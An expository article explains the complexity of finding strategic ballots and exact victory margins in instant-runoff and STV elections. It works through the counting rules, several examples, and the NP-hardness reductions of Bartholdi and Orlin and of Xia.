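# Computing strategic votes and victory margins in instant-runoff and single-transferable-vote elections

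## How the counts work, and the two questions asked about them

In instant-runoff voting (IRV) and the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank the candidates instead of marking just one. IRV fills a single seat. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, pass that candidate's ballots to the next choices marked on them, and repeat until one candidate remains. STV fills several seats and uses a quota, the number of votes that secures a seat. Australia uses IRV to elect its lower house, and Ireland uses it to elect its president. Ireland and Malta use STV to elect members of parliament, and Scotland uses it to elect local councillors.

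Counting such an election is easy, and officials did it by hand before they had computers. Two questions about a count are much harder. A voter who knows how everyone else has voted can ask whether any ranking she might submit would elect the candidate she wants. An official defending a result can ask how few ballots would have to change to alter it. Researchers have proved both questions NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a fast method for answering either one in every possible election would also solve many well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The questions are hard because candidates are eliminated and ballots transferred in sequence, so a few changed ballots can decide who is eliminated next and therefore where thousands of other ballots go.

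### The IRV count

A ballot is a ranking, such as [A, C, B, D] for a voter who likes A best, then C, then B, then D. Many places let voters stop early and rank only some of the candidates. Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, describe the count as a short loop:

1. For each candidate still standing, count the ballots that rank this candidate above all others still standing. The result is the candidate's tally.
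2. Eliminate the candidate with the smallest tally.
3. Go back to step 1 until one candidate is left, who wins.

The transfers happen during step 1. Once a candidate leaves, each of that candidate's ballots counts for the next name on it that is still in the race. A ballot with no such name is exhausted, meaning it is no longer counted.

If $S$ is the set of candidates still standing, the tally $t_S(c)$ is the number of ballots on which $c$ comes first among the members of $S$. The order in which the other candidates were eliminated therefore has no effect on the tallies, which makes IRV far easier to analyse than STV.

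Here is an election with 86 ballots, which Blom and colleagues took from Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, C, B, D |
| 21 | B, C, A, D |
| 10 | C, A, B, D |
| 10 | C, A, D |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |

In the first round A has 40 votes, B 21, C 20 and D 5. D leaves, and all five D ballots name B next, so the second round is A 40, B 26, C 20. C leaves, and all 20 C ballots name A next, so A beats B in the last round by 60 to 26. The elimination order, the sequence in which candidates leave with the winner written last, is D, C, B, A.

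### The STV count

Many theory papers, including Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (2012), use "STV" for the single-winner rule just described. Here STV always means the rule for several seats.

Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins*, set out the version that Scotland uses. Its quota, named after Droop, is

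$$\text{quota} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{valid ballots}}{\text{seats}+1} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the smallest whole number that only as many candidates as there are seats can reach. Every ballot starts with a value of 1, and a candidate's tally is the total value of the ballots in the candidate's pile. Each round then goes one of two ways.

- If some candidate has a quota, the one with the largest tally takes a seat. The ballots in the winner's pile move on to their next choices, but each keeps only a fraction of its value, the transfer value: (tally − quota) / tally. The rest of the value stays behind as the price of the seat.
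- If nobody has a quota, the candidate with the smallest tally leaves, and the ballots move on at whatever value they have at that point.

Transferred ballots skip candidates who already hold a quota. The count ends when all the seats are filled or when the number of remaining candidates equals the number of remaining seats.

Blom and colleagues work through a three-seat example with 1,230 ballots: 250 for A alone, 120 ranking B, A, C, 400 ranking C, D, 110 ranking C, E, D, and 350 for E alone. A quarter of 1,230 is 307.5, so the quota is 308. C has 510 votes and takes the first seat with a surplus of 202. The transfer value is 202/510, or about 0.396. All 510 ballots go to D at that value. The 110 that rank E second skip E, who already has a quota with 350 votes. D, who had no first preferences, now has about 202 votes. E takes the second seat, and E's ballots exhaust because they list no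 one else. No remaining candidate has a quota, so B, who has the fewest votes at 120, is eliminated. B's ballots go to A at full value, giving A 370 votes and the last seat.

Jurisdictions differ in how they transfer surpluses and break ties. Australian counts, for example, generally divide the surplus by the number of ballots in the pile, regardless of each ballot's current value.

The transfer value also makes the order of events matter. Suppose a candidate has 300 votes where the quota is 308, and two other candidates are about to be eliminated, one with 20 ballots and one with 100, all of which list this candidate next. If the 20 arrive first, the candidate is seated with 320 votes and passes on 320 ballots at a value of 0.0375 each. The later 100 skip the seated candidate and go to their next choices at full value. If the 100 arrive first, the candidate is seated with 400 votes and passes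 on 400 ballots at 0.23 each, and the later 20 go to their next choices at full value. In both cases the same candidate is seated and the same two are eliminated, but the ballots passed on carry different values. An analyst of an STV count therefore has to follow the whole election order, the sequence of seatings and eliminations, from the first round.

### Manipulation and the margin of victory

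In this literature, manipulating an election means voting strategically. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, apply the word to any voter who submits something other than her true ranking to get a better outcome, such as a supporter of Ralph Nader who votes for John Kerry to keep George W. Bush out. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, once three or more candidates can win, every rule except dictatorship, including IRV, sometimes rewards such a vote. Their proof left open how hard it is to find such a ballot.

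Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, put this as a yes-or-no question. Given all the other ballots and a candidate *c*, can the voter submit a ranking that makes *c* win? Her own preferences enter only through her choice of *c*. She asks about her favourite first, then her second choice, and so on down to the candidate who would win anyway.

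Endriss (2009), in *Complexity of Voting*, defends the assumption that she knows every other ballot as deliberately generous, because it counts in a voting rule's favour if the task is intractable even for a voter with perfect knowledge. Conitzer and colleagues add that certainty is a special case of any model of uncertainty, so a hardness proof for the informed voter also covers the uninformed one.

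The question has several variants. One voter may act alone, or a coalition may coordinate its ballots. The aim may be to elect a particular candidate (constructive manipulation) or to keep one from winning (destructive manipulation). Voters may also have different weights, as shareholders do.

The margin of victory is a property of an election that has already happened. Xia defines it as the smallest number *k* of cast votes that must be changed to change the winner. For STV, the definition uses the set of winners instead, so replacing one winner is enough. Neither definition depends on who changes the ballots or why. The changes could come from a faulty scanner, a forger or a clerk who misreads handwriting, and they need not serve the voters' wishes.

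Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), in *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, set the margin beside manipulation and bribery, a third problem, in which an outsider pays voters to change their ballots:

| Problem | Goal | Means | Difficulty one would like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of victory | Change the winner | Changing cast ballots | Low |
| Coalition manipulation | Elect a given candidate | Adding ballots | High |
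| Bribery | Elect a given candidate | Changing cast ballots | High |

The last column shows why the same kind of theorem can be good news in one paper and bad news in another. People who worry about strategic voters hope the computation is infeasible, while election officials want the margin quickly because they use it to decide how thoroughly to check the ballots. Xia points out that bribery and the margin are the same problem if the briber only wants to make the current winner lose and the rule always produces exactly one winner.

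A small example from Rivest and colleagues shows how far the margin and manipulation can come apart. Ten voters rank A, B, C; fifteen rank B, A, C; four rank C, A, B. Under IRV, C leaves first and B beats A by 15 to 14. The margin is 1, since one B ballot turned into an A ballot reverses the result. But nobody can manipulate this election. The voters who would rather have someone other than B number only fourteen, and B has a majority of the first preferences whatever those fourteen write. The ballot that has to change belongs to someone who is happy with the outcome. (If only first choices counted, as in plurality voting, the margin on these same ballots would be 3.)

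The margin can be much smaller than the smallest group of voters who could have changed the winner by voting differently, but it is never larger, because changing that group's ballots is enough to change the winner.

### Seventeen ballots or three

A won the 86-ballot election in the last round by 60 to 26. An obvious measure of closeness is the last-round margin, which is half the difference between the final two tallies, rounded up. The difference is 34, so the margin is 17.

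Seventeen changes are enough. If we move B to just above A on 17 of the ballots that count for A in the last round, every other candidate's tally in the earlier rounds stays the same, while A's can only fall and B's can only rise. Either A is now eliminated before the last round, or the same candidates are eliminated as before and the last round is a tie at 43. This argument works in any IRV election, so the last-round margin is an upper bound on the true margin.

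The true margin here is 3. Take three of the five ballots that read D, B, C, A and change them to D, C.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots as cast | A 40, B 21, C 20, D 5: D leaves | A 40, B 26, C 20: C leaves | A 60, B 26: A wins |
| Three ballots changed | A 40, B 21, C 20, D 5: D leaves | A 40, B 23, C 23: tie, B leaves | C 46, A 40: C wins |

The first round is unchanged. In the second, two of D's ballots go to B and three to C, leaving B and C tied at 23. If B is eliminated, all 23 of B's ballots transfer to C and C overtakes A, so the three ballots that went from D to C have determined where 23 others count.

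The margin here depends on how the tie is broken. Blom and colleagues, following Magrino and colleagues, let the imagined adversary who changes the ballots decide every tie, while Xia breaks ties by an order of candidates fixed in advance. Letting the adversary decide can make the computed margin slightly too small but never too large, which is the safer error for anyone protecting a result. The choice makes little difference in this election, because changing a fourth D ballot in the same way puts C ahead of B by 24 to 22, and C wins without a tie-break.

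Two changed ballots are not enough. You can check this by hand because each one narrows the gap between two tallies by at most two.

- For B to win, A must leave while B is standing. A never has fewer than 40 votes, and only 26 ballots place B above A. Closing a gap of 14 takes seven changes.
- D stands above A on five ballots, so the same reasoning gives eighteen changes.
- C can win after beating B or D in the last round, but then A must have left while that rival and C were both standing. With A, B and C standing, C has 20 votes to A's 40, and closing the gap takes ten changes. With A, C and D standing, D has five votes, and it takes eighteen.
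- C can also win after beating A in the last round. If B left before D, then D's 5 votes had to match B's 21, which takes eight changes. If D left before B, then C's 20 had to match B's 26, which takes three.

The search by Blom and colleagues reaches the same answer. With four candidates, a person can work through the cases on paper, but each added candidate multiplies the number of possible elimination orders.

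The three voters whose ballots were changed ranked C above A, so if their rankings were sincere, they could have formed a coalition and elected C themselves by hiding their preference for B. In this election, the same three changes can therefore be both a manipulation and a smallest set of changes that alters the result, which was impossible in the 29-ballot election.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory compares problems by how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the input. Bartholdi and colleagues give the usual convention that a method is efficient if its steps grow no faster than some polynomial in the input size, such as its square or cube. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. Manipulating a plurality election is in P because the voter need only vote for *c* and check whether *c* wins.

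The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. IRV manipulation is in NP, as Endriss explains, because the evidence is the winning ballot, which can be checked by adding it to the others and running the count. The count has no more rounds than there are candidates, so the check is quick if ties are broken in a fixed order. (Xia notes that deciding whether a candidate could win under *some* way of breaking the ties is already hard.) "Is the margin at most *k*?" is in NP for the same reason, with a list of *k* changed ballots as evidence. Nobody knows of comparably short evidence for the answer "no", which an official needs to show that a handful of errors could not have changed the result.

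A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. One NP-complete problem, exact cover by three-element sets, comes up again in the proof about strategic ballots. The task is to decide, given some objects and a list of triples of them, whether one can choose triples so that every object appears in exactly one. The teaching page *Exact Cover by 3-Sets (X3C)* has two small examples with the objects 1 to 6. If the triples are {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {1,2,5}, {2,5,6} and {1,5,6}, the answer is yes, because {2,3,4} and {1,5,6} cover each object once. If they are {1,2,3}, {2,4,5} and {2,5,6}, the answer is no, because any two of them share the object 2. A proposed cover is quick to check, but finding one can be slow. With 30 objects and 100 triples, there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten triples. Clever methods avoid trying most of them,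 but no known method is fast on every list.

A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. The proof that manipulating IRV is hard uses a fast procedure to turn any list of triples into an election in which a winning strategic ballot exists exactly when the list contains an exact cover. A fast method for finding strategic ballots would then give a fast method for solving exact cover, and with it every problem in NP. Translating elections into exact cover instead would show only that manipulating IRV is no harder than exact cover.

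No one has proved that NP-complete problems need exponential time, although "NP-complete" is often explained that way. The exponential time hypothesis stated a precise version of that idea for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It said that on formulas with *n* variables, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of the new algorithm, whose main factor is 2 raised to a power of order $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. That grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but still much faster than any polynomial. The result will not change practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm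 does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the solvers people already use. Whether P equals NP is still an open problem. The hardness proofs for elections never relied on the refuted hypothesis, so they still stand.

In those proofs, the number of candidates grows. A voter facing four candidates has 24 complete rankings to choose from and can test them all. With ten candidates she has about 3.6 million, which is still easy for a computer, and with twenty about 2.4 quintillion. Extra voters add far less work, since doubling the ballots only doubles the adding up. NP-hardness also describes the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no method is fast on every election as the number of candidates grows, but the elections that are slow for a given method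 may be contrived or rare. Endriss warned his students that manipulation may still be easy on average.

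## Why finding one strategic ballot is NP-hard

For many voting rules, a voter who knows every other ballot can quickly find a strategic vote that works, if there is one. Bartholdi and colleagues gave the method in the 1989 paper where they posed the question. The method is greedy, meaning that the voter fills in her ballot from the top, one place at a time, and never changes an earlier choice. She puts her candidate *c* first. In each later place, she puts any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping *c* from winning. If no candidate fits in some place, the method reports that *c* cannot win.

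The Borda count is a good example. With four candidates, each ballot gives three points to the first, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. Suppose a voter wants *c* to win, and the other ballots give *x* 12 points, *y* 11, *c* 10 and *z* 9. She ranks *c* first, which brings *c* to 13. Two more points would bring *x* to 14 and *y* to 13, but *z* only to 11, so she ranks *z* second. One more point would bring *x* to 13, tying *c*, but *y* only to 12, so she ranks *y* third and *x* last. With the ballot *c, z, y, x*, *c* wins by one point.

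The method works for any rule that gives each candidate a score and elects the highest scorer, as long as ranking a candidate lower never raises that candidate's score. Write $S(P,i)$ for candidate $i$'s score when the strategic voter casts ballot $P$. The exact condition is that if everyone below $i$ on a ballot $P'$ is also below $i$ on $P$, then $S(P',i) \le S(P,i)$. So reordering the candidates above $i$ among themselves, or those below $i$ among themselves, does not change $i$'s score.

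To see why this is enough, suppose the method gets stuck although some ballot $P'$ would elect *c*. Among the candidates it has not yet placed, let $u$ be the one whom $P'$ ranks highest. Let $P$ be the unfinished ballot with $u$ in the next free place and the others below in any order. Everyone below $u$ on $P$ is also below $u$ on $P'$, so $u$ scores no more with $P$ than with $P'$. Since *c* is at the top of $P$, *c* scores at least as much as with $P'$. Therefore

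$$S(P,c) \;\ge\; S(P',c) \;>\; S(P',u) \;\ge\; S(P,u),$$

and $u$ could have taken the free place after all. The method tries each candidate at most once in each place, so the number of trials grows no faster than the square of the number of candidates.

Bartholdi and colleagues listed plurality and Borda among the rules that meet the condition, along with Copeland and maximin, which are based on head-to-head contests. Copeland scores a candidate by wins minus losses, and maximin by the candidate's worst result. Weighted mixtures of these scores also meet the condition. Second-order Copeland, which appears in the same paper, does not. It breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the candidates whom each tied candidate beat, much as chess federations do in round-robin tournaments. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating it is NP-complete. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to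 Manipulation in Voting*, point out that the greedy method fails there because reordering candidates far below *c* can change the scores of the candidates *c* beat, and therefore the score of *c*.

### How the greedy method fails under IRV

Under IRV, the method can fail with only four candidates. Suppose 11 ballots rank *c* first, 10 rank *w* then *c*, 6 rank *a* then *w*, and 6 rank *b*, then *a*, then *w*. One more voter wants *c* to win. If *a* and *b* tie for last place, *a* is eliminated.

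| Her ballot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* first | c 12, w 10, a 6, b 6: a leaves | w 16, c 12, b 6: b leaves | w 22, c 12: w wins |
| *a* first, *c* second | c 11, w 10, a 7, b 6: b leaves | a 13, c 11, w 10: w leaves | c 21, a 13: c wins |

The first row is the same whatever she writes below *c*, because *c* stays in the race until the last round and her ballot never transfers. The greedy method therefore stops at second place and wrongly reports that *c* cannot win.

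She helps *c* by voting for *a*. With seven votes, *a* survives longer than *b* and receives *b*'s six ballots. In the first row, those six ballots and *a*'s other six all ended up with *w*. Now they stay with *a*, so *w* is eliminated with only ten votes, all of which go to *c*.

A different choice of score would not make the method work. The ballots *c, a, w, b* and *a, c, w, b* both rank *w* above *b* only, so any score that meets the condition must be the same for *w* on both. The second ballot ranks *c* above fewer candidates than the first does, so the score of *c* cannot be higher on the second. Since *c* scores less than *w* with the first ballot, *c* would have to lose with the second as well, but *c* wins with the second.

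### Turning a list of triples into an election

This leaves open whether some other fast method exists. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that deciding whether any ballot elects *c* under IRV is NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. Membership in NP is easy to show, since anyone can check a winning ballot by running the count.

Bartholdi and Orlin proved NP-hardness by translating instances of exact cover by three-element sets into elections. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, go through the argument step by step, and Dey, Misra and Narahari (2014), in *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*, reprint the ballots. Endriss calls the proof "somewhat tedious", but each of its many parts does something simple.

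Take a list of $n$ triples drawn from $3k$ objects, so that an exact cover consists of $k$ triples. The election has these candidates:

- The voter's favourite is *c*, and *w* is the rival. Every ballot that does not start with *c* ranks *w* above *c*.
- Each object $j$ has a candidate $d_j$, whose supporters all rank *w* next.
- One extra candidate, $d_0$, limits how many triples the voter can choose.
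- Each triple $i$ has two pairs of candidates, $a_i$ and $\bar a_i$, and $b_i$ and $\bar b_i$. The voter's ballot decides who leaves first in the first pair, and that decides who leaves in the second.
- Each triple also has a candidate $g_i$, whom Menton and Singh call a "garbage collector". Ballots from $a_i$ and $\bar a_i$ end up with $g_i$, which keeps them away from *w*.

The example from the previous section has six objects and five triples, numbered 1 to 5 in this order: {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {1,2,5}, {2,5,6} and {1,5,6}. Triples 2 and 5 form the only exact cover. The last column of the table gives the ballot counts for this example, using triple 2 wherever the count depends on the triple.

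| Number of ballots | Ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $12n$ | $c$ | 60 |
| $12n-1$ | $w, c$ | 59 |
| $10n+2k$ | $d_0, w, c$ | 54 |
| $12n-2$ for each object $j$ | $d_j, w, c$ | 58 |
| $12n$ for each triple $i$ | $g_i, w, c$ | 60 |
| $6n+4i-3$ | $a_i, g_i, w, c$ | 35 |
| 2 | $a_i, \bar a_i, g_i, w, c$ | 2 |
| 1 | $a_i, b_i, g_i, w, c$ | 1 |
| $6n+4i-3$ | $\bar a_i, g_i, w, c$ | 35 |
| 2 | $\bar a_i, a_i, g_i, w, c$ | 2 |
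| 1 | $\bar a_i, \bar b_i, g_i, w, c$ | 1 |
| $6n+4i-5$ | $b_i, \bar b_i, w, c$ | 33 |
| 2 for each object $j$ in triple $i$ | $b_i, d_j, w, c$ | 6 in all |
| $6n+4i-1$ | $\bar b_i, b_i, w, c$ | 37 |
| 2 | $\bar b_i, d_0, w, c$ | 2 |

The remaining candidates can follow in any order. (Menton and Singh's printed list leaves $g_i$ off the ballots that pass from one candidate of a triple to another. Those ballots would then reach *w* too early, and the proof would fail.)

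Initially *c* has 60 votes and *w* has 59. Every other ballot ranks *w* above *c*, so *c* can win only if *w* is eliminated before *c*. For that to happen, no candidate whose ballots would pass to *w* can be eliminated earlier. Each of the six object candidates has 58 votes, one fewer than *w*, and all 58 go to *w* if that candidate is eliminated. The voter must therefore use her single ballot to get all six past *w*, along with $d_0$, who has 54 votes.

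### How one ballot makes five decisions

The candidates in triple 1 have the fewest votes, so they are eliminated first. Those in triple 2 have four more votes each, those in triple 3 another four, and so on. The count therefore processes the triples in order.

Within a triple, $a_i$ and $\bar a_i$ start exactly level, one vote behind $b_i$ and $\bar b_i$, who are also level. Here is what happens to triple 2 if the voter's ballot is counting for $a_2$ when its turn comes:

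| | $a_2$ | $\bar a_2$ | $b_2$ | $\bar b_2$ | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First elimination | 39 | 38 | 39 | 39 | $\bar a_2$ |
| Second elimination | 41 | | 39 | 40 | $b_2$ |
| Third elimination | 41 | | | 73 | $a_2$ |

Her vote breaks the first tie, so $\bar a_2$ leaves. Two of the $\bar a_2$ ballots go to $a_2$, and one goes to $\bar b_2$. That one ballot breaks the second tie, so $b_2$ leaves. Most of the $b_2$ ballots go to $\bar b_2$, who is then safe for a long time. The candidates for objects 2, 3 and 4 get two each of the remaining six, which raises them from 58 votes to 60 and puts them ahead of *w*. Then $a_2$ leaves with 41 votes, just before the candidates of triple 3, who have at least 42.

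If her ballot is counting for $\bar a_2$ instead, $a_2$ is eliminated first, then $\bar b_2$, then $\bar a_2$. Two of the $\bar b_2$ ballots go to $d_0$, and the object candidates gain no votes.

So ranking $a_i$ amounts to choosing triple $i$, and ranking $\bar a_i$ amounts to leaving it out. The candidate she used is always the last of the three to leave, and at that moment her ballot moves on to the next name she wrote, ready to break the tie in the next triple. One ballot can therefore settle all five triples in turn. To choose the second and the fifth, she writes

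$$\bar a_1,\; a_2,\; \bar a_3,\; \bar a_4,\; a_5,\; c,$$

followed by the others in any order. Fifteen candidates leave, three for each triple, before *w* or any of the object candidates is at risk.

### Why *c* wins exactly when a cover exists

After those fifteen eliminations *w* still has 59 votes, and the outcome depends on whether any of $d_0, \dots, d_6$ has fewer.

| Triples chosen | $d_0$ | Object candidates | Next to leave | Outcome |
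|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2,3,4}, {1,5,6} | 60 | all 60 | $w$, with 59 | $c$ wins |
| {1,2,3}, {1,5,6} | 60 | $d_1$ 62, $d_4$ 58, the rest 60 | $d_4$ | $c$ loses |
| {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {1,5,6} | 58 | all at least 60 | $d_0$ | $c$ loses |

In the first row, *w* is eliminated and all 59 of *w*'s ballots go to *c*, who then has 120 votes, including the voter's own. The seven *d* candidates are eliminated next, with 60 votes each. Their ballots rank *w* next and then *c*, so they transfer to *c*, who then has 540 votes. Nobody else has more than 159 at that stage, and *c* wins.

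The second choice of triples misses object 4. Object 4's candidate is eliminated before *w*, whose total rises to 117 votes, while *c* stays at 61 as long as *w* is in the race. The third choice covers every object but uses one triple too many. Only omitted triples give votes to $d_0$, two each, so omitting just two leaves $d_0$ with too few votes.

The same arithmetic works for any list. If she chooses $q$ triples, $d_0$ ends this stage with $12n + 2(k-q)$ votes, and each $d_j$ with $12n-2$ plus two for every chosen triple that contains object $j$. For $d_0$ and every $d_j$ to beat *w*, which has $12n-1$ votes, she must choose at most $k$ triples and cover every object at least once. Since $k$ triples have only $3k$ places for the $3k$ objects, no object can appear twice, and the chosen triples form an exact cover.

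The voter cannot do better with a ballot that does not follow this pattern. If she gives no vote to $a_i$ or $\bar a_i$, the tie-breaking rule decides between them. Exactly one of $b_i$ and $\bar b_i$ is still eliminated early, because the first one eliminated transfers enough ballots to put the other above $12n$. Every possible ballot therefore leads to some choice of triples. If she uses her vote to support one neglected object candidate, that candidate only draws level with *w*, so the proof needs a tie-breaking rule that keeps *w* in the race at that point. With such a rule, *c* can win if and only if the list contains an exact cover.

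A reduction also has to be fast. This one only involves writing down ballots, which can be done without knowing whether a cover exists. For $n$ triples and $3k$ objects, the election has $5n+3k+3$ candidates and $44n^2+36nk+44n-4k-1$ ballots besides the voter's own. The example has 34 candidates and 1,671 such ballots, while a list of 100 triples on 30 objects gives 533 candidates and 480,359 ballots. The voter has 32 patterns of choices to test in the example and $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, in the larger election.

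Menton and Singh note that filling in just the first $n$ places of her ballot is already NP-hard, since all the difficulty lies there. Letting her rank only some of the candidates does not help her either. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) gives a short proof that anything a voter or coalition can achieve under IRV with incomplete rankings can also be achieved with complete ones. If a short ballot that helps elect *c* already lists *c*, the names added below never count. If it does not, she can add *c* directly after the names she listed. The ballot then counts for *c* from the moment it would otherwise have been exhausted, and an extra vote cannot hurt a candidate who would have won without it.

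The theorem also covers the general STV problem, in which the number of seats can vary, because that problem includes the single-seat case.

### When more support makes a candidate lose

In the 34-ballot count, *c* wins if the last voter writes *a, c, w, b* but loses if she moves *c* up one place and writes *c, a, w, b*. A voting rule is monotone if raising the winner on some ballots, without reordering the other candidates, never makes the winner lose. IRV is not monotone. According to Menton and Singh, Doron and Kronick called it a "perverse social choice function" in 1977 for that reason.

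Woodall (1995), in *Monotonicity*, describes officials who are about to declare *a* elected when they discover that two ballots in the *b, c, a* pile actually read *a, b, c*. Correcting the mistake gives *a* more support but can make *a* lose. Suppose the piles appear to hold 11 ballots for *a, b, c*, 10 for *b, c, a* and 9 for *c, a, b*. Then *c* is eliminated, and *a* beats *b* by 20 to 10. After the correction, *a* has 13 first preferences, *b* has 8 and *c* has 9. Now *b* is eliminated, the eight *b* ballots go to *c*, and *a* loses by 17 to 13.

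The elections in the hardness proof behave the same way. In the 34-candidate example, the voter elects *c* by ranking *c* sixth. If she moves *c* to first, her ballot no longer breaks any of the five ties. If the tie-breaking rule then removes each $a_i$ before $\bar a_i$, she chooses no triples and *c* loses.

Bartholdi and Orlin's second theorem is that deciding whether an election under this rule violates monotonicity is NP-complete. A "yes" answer is easy to check, since anyone who has the altered ballots can run the count before and after the change, but finding the right alteration is hard. Bartholdi and Orlin concluded that voters might regard the defect as less threatening because it is in effect hidden and hard to exploit.

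NP-hardness offers some reassurance about strategic voting but little about fairness, since Woodall's candidate loses the seat without anyone planning it. The theorem also concerns elections with many candidates. In a three-way race like the thirty-ballot example, anyone who has the ballots can find the violation by hand.

### The case for complexity as protection

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem left designers of voting rules with little hope of ruling out strategic voting altogether. Bartholdi and colleagues suggested in 1989 that a rule open to manipulation in principle could still be safe in practice, because working out the right ballot would take too long even for voters with free and perfect information. Their example, second-order Copeland, was an obscure rule, whereas IRV is used to elect governments. Bartholdi and Orlin, quoted in Walsh's *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability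 of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), called STV "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use" in its computational resistance to manipulation.

Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to want a barrier against strategic voting, though not everyone agrees that it does harm. A candidate whom most people like can lose if voters desert that candidate because they expect others to, and afterwards nobody will know how popular the candidate was. Strategic voting also gives well-informed voters more influence and takes effort that everyone could have spent elsewhere. A computational barrier seems least suited to preventing unequal influence, since a campaign with programmers and good data can search through many more ballots than a voter working by hand.

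Bartholdi and Orlin stressed that their result does not assume that voters are ignorant of each other's preferences, as earlier defenses of voting rules often had. But the voter in the proof must know the other ballots extremely accurately. Her vote decides between $a_2$ and $\bar a_2$ only because they are exactly level. If $a_2$ has two ballots fewer than she thinks, $a_2$ is eliminated first despite her vote, and her plan fails. A real voter has opinion polls at best, and her uncertainty may protect the election more than the difficulty of the computation does.

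The other main assumption is that the number of candidates can grow without limit. The proof uses five candidates for every triple, and Walsh includes this condition when stating the theorem. In almost every election in Walsh's experiments, even with as many as 128 candidates, it was easy either to find a manipulation or to prove that none existed.

Several rules besides IRV are now known to be NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh's list includes Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. The elimination rounds seem to cause the difficulty, because the greedy method works for an ordinary Borda count, which differs from Baldwin's rule only in lacking those rounds. In 2011, two research groups proved that the ordinary Borda count is also NP-hard to manipulate when two voters coordinate their ballots. Menton and Singh, who survey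 those proofs, note that Slovenia, Kiribati and Nauru have used some form of the Borda count in political elections.

Complexity can also make manipulation hard to detect. Dey and colleagues consider an official who suspects a voter after the count. They call her a possible manipulator if some other ranking places the actual winner above another candidate *y* but would have elected *y* had she cast it. If that were her true ranking, she would have had a reason to hide it. The test cannot prove that she did, since only she knows her true preferences. Using almost the same election as Bartholdi and Orlin, Dey and colleagues proved that under IRV even this limited test is NP-complete for a single suspect. Under the Borda count, an official can run it quickly for a coalition of any size, including coalitions whose votes would have been NP-hard to plan.

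## Why the exact margin is NP-hard

Xia reports that the conjecture that IRV margins are hard to compute comes from the 2011 paper by Magrino and colleagues. Three months after that paper appeared, two of its authors presented a proof, which is outlined in the slides by Rivest and colleagues. Xia published the full version in 2012. It takes about half a page because it builds on Bartholdi and Orlin's proof that finding a strategic ballot is hard. Xia only had to convert an election in which a voter seeks a strategic ballot into one in which an official seeks the margin.

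### From a strategic ballot to a margin of one

Start with $n-1$ ballots and a candidate *c* whom one more voter would like to elect. At least one of the ballots must rank *c* first, as many do in Bartholdi and Orlin's elections. Now make two additions:

1. Write a new candidate *d* directly below *c* on each of the $n-1$ ballots.
2. Add $n$ ballots that rank *d* first and the others in any order.

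The new election has $2n-1$ ballots, and *d* wins with $n$ first preferences, a bare majority. Xia claims that changing one ballot can make *d* lose exactly when the voter in the original election can cast a ballot that elects *c*.

After any single change, *d* still has at least $n-1$ first preferences. The other candidates share at most $n$ votes, so while two or more of them remain, the weakest has at most $n/2$. That is less than $n-1$ when $n \ge 3$, so *d* always reaches the last round.

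Suppose the voter has a ballot that elects *c*. Take one of the ballots that start with *d* and replace it with hers, adding *d* at the bottom. As long as *c* is in the race, none of the original ballots can count for *d*, because *c* is just above *d* on all of them. The other candidates therefore have the same tallies as in the original election with her vote included, and they are eliminated in the same order. Only *c* and *d* remain, and *c* wins by $n$ votes to $n-1$.

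In the other direction, suppose that changing one ballot unseats *d*.

- The changed ballot must have ranked *d* first. Otherwise *d* would still have a majority.
- The opponent in the last round must be *c*. Against anyone else, *d* has the $n-1$ remaining ballots that start with *d*, plus at least one that starts with *c* and continues with *d*. That makes $n$, a majority.
- The changed ballot must now rank *c* above *d*, because *c* has only $n-1$ other votes in the last round and needs $n$.

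Removing *d* from the changed ballot leaves a ranking of the original candidates. Since *d* took no votes from any of them before the last round, this ranking elects *c* in the original election.

The 34-ballot election from the previous section illustrates the construction. Given the other 33 ballots, the last voter could elect *c* by writing *a, c, w, b* but not by putting *c* first. Adding a candidate *d* and 34 ballots for *d* to those 33 gives an election with 67 ballots.

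| One *d* ballot becomes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no change) | d 34, c 11, w 10, a 6, b 6: a leaves | d 34, w 16, c 11, b 6: b leaves | d 34, w 22, c 11: c leaves | d 45, w 22: d wins |
| *c, w, a, b, d* | d 33, c 12, w 10, a 6, b 6: a leaves | d 33, w 16, c 12, b 6: b leaves | d 33, w 22, c 12: c leaves | d 44, w 23: d wins |
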